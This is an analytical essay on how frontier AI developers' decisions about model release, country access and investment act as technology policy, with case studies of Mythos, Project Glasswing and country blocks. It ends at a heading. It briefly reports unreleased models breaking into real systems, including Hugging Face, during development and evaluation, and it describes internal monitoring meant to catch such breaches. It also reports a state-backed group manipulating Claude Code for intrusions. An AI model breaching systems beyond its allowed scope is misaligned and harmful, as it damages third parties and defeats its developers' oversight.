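# Company decisions on AI release, foreign access and investment as technology policy, and how far governments can steer them

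## What does it mean for company decisions to act as technology policy?

Technology policy is the measures governments use to influence which technologies exist, who may use them and where their industry grows. These measures usually include research funding, subsidies, safety rules and export controls. In artificial intelligence (AI), a handful of private companies decide many of the same matters as they run their business. They decide when a new model goes on sale, which countries' residents may use it, and how many billions of dollars to spend on the data centres that will train the next one. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on international AI governance, that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, while states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves.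 How far governments can use those powers to move the companies is disputed.

The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American ones.

### Models, access and compute

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer can offer a model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company, and customers send their requests over the internet. The developer can refuse customers, including by country, and can switch the service off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and after that neither the developer nor its government can take them back. The leading American models are mostly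 hosted, while many of the strongest Chinese ones have open weights. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models.

Training and running a model both take compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, which companies install in data centres in very large numbers. Chips are a natural target for export control, a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people. They are expensive physical goods that are shipped across borders, and few companies can make the best ones. Export control fits a hosted model badly because people abroad can use the model without its weights crossing a border, as when someone in Paris sends a request to a server in Virginia.

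### Three decisions with public effects

Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, a selected group of companies and agencies got the model first so that they could repair their own systems. A government worried about cyberattacks might have designed something similar, with a period of restricted access, a list of approved holders and priority for defenders. But Anthropic drew up this list, and organisations left off it had no statutory right of appeal.

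A company's decisions about foreign access can look like diplomacy. Early in June 2026, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU lost that access within days, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Until that order, the EU, representing 27 countries, had been negotiating over a strategic good with a company, where one would expect it to deal with a trade ministry.

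The investment decision is the least visible of the three to ordinary users and probably has the longest-lasting effects. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware for Colossus, a supercomputer owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $7 billion. Companies own a growing share of such systems, while governments usually build only a few, for research. Spending on that scale helps determine how much AI capacity a country has, how much electricity its grid must carry and which regions get the construction work, all of which industrial policy normally tries to influence. It also leaves officials short of information, and the same paper warns that governments increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure in their own territory.

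### De facto technology policy and its neighbours

A company's decision is de facto technology policy when no public body made or ordered it and it settles, for many people outside the company, a matter that governments usually settle through technology policy.

The definition depends on a decision's effects, whatever the company's motives. RUSI notes that some observers saw the restricted launch of Mythos as a publicity stunt. Even if they were right, the launch still determined which organisations had the model. Scale matters too, since a small firm that delays an app does not determine what others can do. Once a government issues a binding order, the decision is ordinary public policy and the company carries it out. Requests are harder to classify. A company that grants a request it could safely have refused has still made the decision itself, but if refusing would have seriously harmed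 it, the government has made at least part of the decision.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes a related idea, "de facto public authority", which means private rule-setting that has public effects but lacks the usual public authorisation. That paper deals mainly with rules, such as what a platform lets people say or what guardrails a developer builds into a model. De facto technology policy also includes decisions that set no rules, such as how large to build a data centre. This brings it closer to what the political economist Susan Strange called structural power, the power to shape the framework in which others act rather than to influence a particular decision. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies Strange's concept to AI.

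Lobbying differs from a company decision that acts as policy, because a lobbyist only tries to influence what the government decides. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit models for testing 30 days before general release. Chatham House writes that the period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The president could still have refused to sign the order, whereas Anthropic did not have to persuade any official before choosing its partners for Mythos.

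Industry self-regulation consists of rules that companies adopt for their own conduct, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises these commitments because no democratic body authorised them and no forum exists where developers must justify their safety decisions. Self-regulation can produce de facto policy, as when a developer withholds a model because its own safety rules require it. But some self-imposed rules affect nobody outside the company, and a company can also make de facto policy without consulting any rule, for example by spending $7 billion on a machine.

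De facto policy differs from regulatory capture, in which regulated companies bend the rules to suit their own interests, because it can arise where there is no regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. RUSI uses the word "capture" for pressure in the opposite direction: without a common standard for access, each developer has to negotiate on its own with its government, which can then more easily shape what the company sells. Because influence runs both ways, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) sorts relations between states and AI companies into four kinds, according to which side acts and whether its action strengthens or weakens the other.

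### Lindblom on the power of investors

The idea that business decisions do part of the work of government is much older than AI. The Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom gave it a classic statement in *Politics and Markets* (1977), and Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* goes through the argument in detail. In a market economy, governments let companies decide what to invest in, which technology to use, where to build and how to organise the work, and everyone's living depends on these decisions. Customers have little control over them because they can only decline to buy. Voters blame the government when jobs vanish or growth stops, but the government cannot order a company to invest and can only make investment attractive. An official who understands this will look after business without having to be, in Lindblom's words, "bribed, duped, or pressured".

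A 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books distinguishes three powers that it attributes to companies: discretion over investment and innovation, the ability to extract favours from governments that need growth, and political spending. Only political spending is lobbying in the everyday sense. Companies make de facto technology policy by using their discretion, which also enables them to extract favours.

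Blokland illustrates the argument with Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg. Tesla had put roughly €5 billion into the plant, and the state's annual output is about €74 billion. The state's Social Democratic leaders courted Musk, and the project required them to change zoning plans, provide roads and move a railway station two kilometres. Environmental tests and appeals by local groups still delayed the final permit, and the plant, which should have started production in July 2021, opened in March 2022. The case supports both Lindblom's view that companies "get a great deal" and his admission that they do not always get their way.

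If the argument holds for AI, governments will offer frontier developers land, power and permits, and will soften or drop rules that seem to threaten investment, often before any company has complained. Singh and Reuel similarly expect that where a country's economy depends on the technology industry, a threat to relocate may be enough to deter strict oversight. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes the dilemma for governments, which must choose between exposing citizens to risk and perhaps driving innovation elsewhere.

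This is hard to test because anticipation leaves few traces. When no minister proposes a rule, the result looks the same whether ministers feared losing investment or simply thought the rule a bad idea. The useful cases are those in which a government announced a measure and then withdrew it. It is also unclear how much bargaining power the companies have. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls the frontier developers commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings and they depend on investors' confidence. Such a company can hardly stop building to punish a government. But a government whose economic growth depends on the same confidence has good reason not to disturb it.

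### Farrell and Newman on network hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how some governments gain power, where Lindblom explains why they give way. As international networks for money, information and goods grow, new users tend to join where most others already are, so traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with authority over one can use it to gather information from what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut out its adversaries, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

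Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that banks set up in the 1970s to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. According to Lawfare, the United States used SWIFT data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to pursue organisations that funded terrorist groups, and in 2012 the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

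To use a hub in this way, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that allow such use. When Farrell and Newman wrote, for example, the United States could require its internet companies to hand over information, but it had no institutions for demanding that they cut other states out of the network.

A hosted frontier model is a hub in this sense. The theory therefore predicts that the government with jurisdiction over the developer can find out who uses the model and exclude some users, if its law gives it the power to do so. Most other governments should be able to do neither. Control should fail for open-weight models because a downloaded copy no longer depends on a hub. One would also expect those excluded to look for alternatives, as Germany did before the First World War, when it tried to develop wireless because Britain dominated the submarine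 cables.

The theory explains less about whether a government will want to use its position. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on advanced chips. American jurisdiction over the developers had not changed. Chesterman takes the episode as evidence of how contingent state power is.

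Lindblom's account and Farrell and Newman's conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. A government cannot force an unwilling investor to build, but it can order a company to stop a service that is already running. If both accounts are right, governments will coax companies to invest but give them orders about access. Release falls in between, because a government can forbid a launch but cannot make a model ready.

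### Compliance, change and effect

A government steers a company when it causes the company to act differently than it otherwise would have, in the direction the government intended. Judging whether this has happened, and whether it did any good, requires three tests.

The test of compliance is whether the company did what the government wanted. This is usually the easiest test to apply, since one can compare the text of the demand with what the company did. It means little when the demand is vague, because almost any conduct satisfies a request to "consult closely".

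The test of change is whether the company acted differently from how it had planned to act. This test is much harder to apply, because it requires knowing what the company would have done without the government's demand. The best evidence is a plan the company published before the demand. If there is no such plan, the company can be compared with a similar one that received no demand. The company's later account of its motives is weaker evidence, because the company may want credit for cooperating or sympathy for what it lost by doing so.

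Effect is whether the company's response advanced the government's aim. Judging it requires knowing that aim, and governments often have several. An export control meant both to slow a rival's army and to protect sales at home can succeed at one and fail at the other.

Compliance alone is weak evidence that a government request influenced a company. Suppose that a developer, Larkfield, announces in January that it will release a model on 15 May and give a government testing agency access on 31 March, 45 days earlier. In February the government asks all developers for 30 days of access before release, so that the agency can use the models to find flaws in the software that runs power stations and the operators can fix them before attackers have the same tool. Larkfield agrees and keeps to its schedule, giving the agency 15 days more than the government requested. The government can list Larkfield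 as a cooperating company, but the request changed nothing, because Larkfield had already announced both dates. If the operators repair their systems in time, it will be because of Larkfield's original plan.

Suppose instead that Larkfield had planned to give the agency only ten days but, because of the request, postponed its release to allow 30. The company has then both complied and changed course, and the agency has 20 more days. Whether the power stations are any safer depends on what the agency and the operators do with those days, and on whether a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model in the meantime, which would give the attackers their tool anyway.

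## How do developers decide when to release a model, and to whom?

A developer's decision to release a frontier model consists of several smaller decisions made over weeks or months, some of them before training ends.

### From training to the first users

A developer first tests what the model can do and compares the results with its safety framework, a published document that describes which abilities would be dangerous and how the company will respond to them. In June 2026 OpenAI tested whether its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could break into well-defended software. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Sol found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. OpenAI judged that Sol had not reached the most serious cyber threshold in its framework.

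Developers then add safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and setting up separate systems to monitor its conversations. For Sol, a larger model reviews the riskiest conversations and can withhold an answer. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 chips running for a year, to attack its own defences, and planned two more weeks of tests by people.

The company also needs enough compute to serve the model, and it has to set a price per token, a short piece of text. OpenAI priced Sol at $30 per million tokens of output and a smaller sister model, Luna, at $6. A high price may cover the cost of running a large model or hold down demand when chips are scarce, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

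Companies seldom publish how they weigh a rival's launch date, but their safety rules do account for what rivals do. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

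Last, the company chooses who gets the model first. A staged release starts with a selected group, which lets the company see how people use the model while few have it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way at the US government's request. Anthropic had done the same with Mythos in April on its own initiative.

### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks differ most in what would make a company delay a release.

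OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, but only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability would make an existing danger considerably worse, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A model with "Critical" capability would create an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, for instance, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI promises to stop developing such a model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

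Anthropic promises less in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For each dangerous ability, the July 2026 version sets out what the company plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The clearest promise to delay applies when Anthropic is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. The February 2026 version also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them.

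Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resembles OpenAI's more than Anthropic's. The September 2025 version lists "critical capability levels". Before launching a model that has reached one of these levels, the company must review a written case that the model is safe enough.

In all three companies, the people who approve a release work for the company or sit on its boards. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors. Anthropic needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable.

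The companies also decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, objects that no outside evaluator had checked GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although outsiders had checked the other categories. It also argues that the threshold comes too late, because one of its two definitions requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. By then OpenAI would have made about three years' worth of progress.

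The companies can also change their rules without outside permission. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

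### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

The most disputed change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a commitment from a new version of its safety policy. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safety work fell behind, whatever its competitors did.

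Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but more powerful models arrived before the studies ended. Some of the safeguards in the old policy were also more than any single company could provide. The research institute RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models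 reached the thresholds, but this had mostly not happened.

The critics were less interested in these reasons than in what a promise is worth if the company can withdraw it when it becomes burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no developer's safety commitments mean anything. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read an early draft of the policy. He thought the company was going into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk could not keep up with the models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

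Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked, because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote would have let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. In their reading, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could loosen if others did not match them. Under the rewritten policy, it starts with looser ones that it will tighten if others do, or if it has a clear lead. They disliked the change at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. They still expect it to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

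I find the footnote more telling than the promise: a commitment with that exception would probably have given way the first time it mattered.

The rewrite does leave governments without a published plan against which to judge whether a later request changed anything.

The argument from competition also implies that a rule binding every developer could make them all slow down, which none will do alone. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's own logic means it should be pressing harder for such rules.

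### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still held back a model, Mythos Preview, because of the danger of cyberattacks. Its framework had no threshold for this danger, and the February version had removed even the passing references to cyberattacks in earlier versions. The framework allows Anthropic to take precautions beyond those it requires, as it did in this case.

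Tests of the model had alarmed Anthropic. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

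On 7 April Anthropic opened Mythos Preview, by invitation only, to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free usage and set a price of $125 per million output tokens after that. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available and would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

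The criteria became clearer on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each maintained software that could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic wrote these criteria and judged who met them. The expansion brought in organisations from power, water and healthcare, sectors the first group had barely covered.

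Governments had a limited part in the original release. In April Anthropic mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence, but its announcement does not indicate that they chose the partners. In June it said that several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others had shaped the expansion. The government took direct control only later that month, with the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

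On the day of the launch, the independent software developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The early results partly support him. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic reported that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is repaired. In October Anthropic replaced the single list with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

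### Models that only the developer uses

Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview for weeks before the public heard of it. Developers normally use new models for research and programming while they prepare them for sale, and a rule that takes effect at release does not cover this period. Chatham House makes the related point that controls imposed just before a launch do nothing to slow development.

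Internal use can harm outsiders too. In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Customers had no access to the model, so restrictions on customers could not have prevented the breach. Axios reports that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had monitored the internal uses it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all such training and tests on its stronger models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20%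 to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The frameworks do cover some internal use. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. OpenAI's rule on Critical models applies during development and was tested in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and let the rest continue. That was less than the complete halt the framework prescribes for a Critical model whose safeguards OpenAI has not yet specified. Whether OpenAI kept to its rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the new controls count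 as the missing safeguard standard, both of which OpenAI judged for itself.

### Publishing the weights

Anthropic could have reversed every step in the Mythos release by removing a partner, tightening the safeguards or switching the model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these options. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to use it. People with the weights can also train the model further so that it stops refusing requests.

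A developer needs much more confidence to publish a model's weights than to launch a hosted model. It has to consider both what the model can do today and what skilled users might do with it using tools that don't exist yet. Waiting keeps both options open, since the company can still publish the weights later. Developers' safety frameworks treat the theft of weights as a route to catastrophe and call for expensive security to prevent it. Publishing the weights of an equally dangerous model would give would-be thieves the same access.

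There is still a serious case for publishing a model's weights. Outside researchers can study the model without the developer's consent, and users cannot lose access because a company or a foreign government changes its mind, as happened to the EU in June. For most models, which are much less capable than Mythos, these benefits may easily outweigh the risk. But once one developer publishes a dangerous model, other developers' restraint protects people much less, and people around the world already use Chinese open-weight models.

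### What best explains actual delays?

The strongest evidence that safety concerns delay releases is OpenAI's conduct in August 2026. It stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI is unlikely to have used safety as an excuse for a commercial delay, because doing so drew attention to its own model's break-in. The company told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. But it did not close the gap in its monitoring until after the breach, which suggests that a visible accident influenced it more than its written rules had.

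The restricted launch of Mythos is harder to interpret. The software flaws were real, and maintainers repaired the examples Anthropic described. But the restricted launch also brought publicity and gave some very large customers an early look at the product. A shortage of compute could have contributed, since Mythos Preview cost about four times as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Anthropic gave away a great deal of usage and quadrupled the number of organisations with access within two months, which counts against that explanation. Neither Anthropic in April nor OpenAI in August gave a chip shortage as a reason, though companies have little incentive to tell customers and investors about one.

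Competition better explains why release delays are short than why they happen at all. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, after which holding Mythos back would protect very little. By late June, less than three months after the Mythos launch, OpenAI was already describing GPT-5.6 Sol as "competitive with" it on one important cybersecurity benchmark.

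The public record probably overstates the role of safety in delaying releases, because companies announce the delays that reflect well on them. A developer that postpones a model because it performed badly, or because there were no chips to run it, can say nothing. Safety is still the best explanation for why developers chose to wait in the known cases, where the position of rivals best predicts how long a delay will last.

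## How do developers decide which countries may use their models?

The developer of a hosted model can refuse any customer, so it has to choose which countries to serve. OpenAI publishes a list of the places where it supports its application programming interface (API), the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The 2026 list omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela without explanation. It includes Afghanistan, Myanmar and Sudan, so a country evidently does not have to be democratic or friendly to the United States to qualify.

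Law explains some of the gaps. Long-standing US embargoes rule out most business with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and companies hold some products back from Europe because of its rules. No such embargo covers ordinary software services in China, by far the largest market that OpenAI leaves out. Chinese law is also an obstacle. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that every AI service for the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it opens. But selling a Chinese engineering firm API access for its own use is not offering a service to the public, so American developers have largely made their own decision about such sales.

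### Lists, checks and contracts

A company can enforce a list of supported countries only if it can tell where its customers are. In 2025 Anthropic required Claude Pro subscribers to be physically in a supported place and to log in with a phone number from one. OpenAI blocks customers whose payment method comes from outside its list, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Anthropic has also begun to ask some users for a passport or other government identity document and a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes this as a rollout for "a few use cases", so most customers probably never face these checks.

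A phone number or bank card links an account to a country, and a registration number links it to a company, but none of these shows who owns the company or for whom it is buying. Developers therefore use their terms of service, the contract every customer accepts, to forbid resale or exclude companies with certain owners. A customer can still sign up in violation of these terms, but they entitle the developer to close the account once it discovers the violation.

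Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, from data centres in the regions they choose to serve, so Anthropic relies on them to turn away the customers it does not want. The news site Mugglehead reports that Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership also applies to customers who buy through Amazon and Google.

### OpenAI's block on China, July 2024

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers by email that from 9 July it would take further measures to block API traffic from places not on its list of supported countries and regions. *US’ OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (Shi, 2024) reports that the list then had 188 entries and that the block affected mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao.

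OpenAI had not officially supported any of these places before the email, so it was changing its enforcement, not its policy. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that the company used to refuse requests when it detected a virtual private network (VPN), software that hides a user's location, but otherwise appeared to serve customers in unsupported countries. The change also affected customers elsewhere whose apps had users in those countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received the warning and tried to comply but could not tell which of their several projects was producing the traffic.

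No US law required the block. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the United States first used export controls against an AI model, rather than the chips used to train it, in June 2026, almost two years after the block. OpenAI's spokeswoman told reporters that the company was taking "additional steps" against traffic from unsupported regions. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described this as enforcing an existing policy.

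OpenAI did not disclose how much revenue it gave up from customers it did not officially serve. Cutting them off presumably made it harder for critics to accuse the company of supplying China's AI industry while Washington was restricting chips, and harder for Chinese competitors to study its models' answers.

Chinese companies gained customers. Baidu offered former OpenAI users 50 million free tokens for its own model, plus more to match their remaining OpenAI credit. Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also invited them to switch. In the state-owned China Daily, Zhang (2024), in *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers*, conceded that start-ups that had built products on OpenAI's API might suffer, but predicted that the block would push Chinese companies to innovate. A state newspaper would probably present the news favourably whatever its effect, but the French news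 agency AFP similarly wrote a year later, in a report carried by RTÉ, that the absence of ChatGPT and its American competitors had spurred the growth of Chinese models.

### Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025

Anthropic already barred customers in China, but it noticed that Chinese companies were still using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 it prohibited this too. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any organisation whose owners subject it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

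A software firm in Singapore that is 60% owned by a Beijing company loses access to Claude, even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore. A 40% stake might also disqualify the firm if it came with control, because the 50% threshold is only one example of what the rule covers. The rule does not concern citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris can still subscribe. Anthropic wrote the rule itself, but it resembles the ownership test that the US Treasury has long applied to companies owned by people under sanctions.

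Anthropic's main reason for the rule was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their managers prefer. It also objected to distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. It said Chinese companies could use this technique to advance their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. Anthropic is one of those companies, so the rule protects its business as well as American security.

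Anthropic cited no law requiring its limits on sales to companies under Chinese control, and its competitors' behaviour suggests that there was none, since such a law would also have applied to OpenAI and Google. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic the first American AI company to limit sales in this way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that it was still the only frontier developer to do so.

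Estimates of the cost come only from Anthropic. At the time, an unnamed executive put it in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", Mugglehead reported. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote of "several hundred million dollars in revenue". Neither said what period the figure covered or how it was calculated, and some of the excluded customers may have regained access through intermediaries.

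In return for the revenue it lost by restricting service to Chinese-owned firms, Anthropic gained some protection against imitators and a good argument in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had been calling publicly for technological sanctions on China, a position that would have looked odd while Chinese subsidiaries were paying customers. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, said that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to "freeload" on American research. Two months later, in a dispute with the Pentagon over how it could use Claude, Amodei cited the lost revenue as proof that Anthropic put America's lead ahead of its own short-term interest. The argument won the company little credit, since the Pentagon was by then threatening to label it a security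 risk.

Both companies moved in the direction of US policy towards China and went further than the law then required, and Anthropic went further than any competitor. Neither company was obeying a government, so these cases don't show governments steering companies.

### How access leaks

People in blocked countries have several ways around these controls. OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* describes users who relied on VPNs or third-party apps, and programmers who sent their requests through servers abroad. A reseller in a supported country can buy access in its own name and pass it on, so the developer sees an ordinary customer with a valid card. A foreign subsidiary is even harder to catch because it is a real, registered company. Applying an ownership rule to it requires tracing its shareholders, who may own it through several layers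 of holding companies.

Nobody has published a reliable measure of how often people get around country restrictions, but Anthropic has admitted that it happens. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, in which the company warned investors that its compliance measures had not always worked and that third parties had circumvented its controls. Anthropic had also reported some of its own failures to comply with export rules.

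How much evasion matters depends on the restriction's purpose. If the aim is to handicap Chinese businesses, a block that some users evade still helps, because companies that rely on resellers pay extra and may lose service suddenly, so few would build an important product that way. If the aim is to keep a dangerous tool from a hostile government, a handful of accounts can defeat the restriction. In September 2025, the month of the ownership rule, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-backed group had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, in attempts to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, a few of which succeeded. Distillation falls between these cases, because an imitator needs a great many answers from the stronger model but can collect them through many small accounts.

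The hacking case also shows an advantage of hosted access. Because the attackers were using Anthropic's service, the company could detect and block them.

### Chinese weights abroad

By contrast, China's leading developers have mostly published their models' weights for anyone in the world. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June 2026, the day after the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two best models. The licence lets anyone use, change or resell the model, and Z.ai advertised it as AI without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the release as a response to the US government, but a model takes months to train, so the order could have affected little more than the timing and the advertising.

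Publishing a model's weights lets foreigners use it without trusting the developer with their data. A European bank that would not send its data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own computers. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some purposes, because users can run open ones "with relatively little risk". Publication also spares a developer much of the computing power needed to serve users worldwide, which probably matters to companies short of advanced chips.

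Governments are among the users. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Alibaba's Qwen is the base for Singapore's national model, a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are also building data centres.

Download counts support the same conclusion, but less strongly. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, a secondary source, reports that Qwen had overtaken Llama, from the American company Meta, on Hugging Face by September 2025. It also reports that Qwen had been downloaded more than a billion times by January 2026 and that other people have built over 200,000 models from it. But in the same source, Chinese models lead American ones only narrowly, with 17.1% of developers' downloads against 15.8%. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a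 company may download it once and serve a million customers.

### What the OpenRouter figures measure

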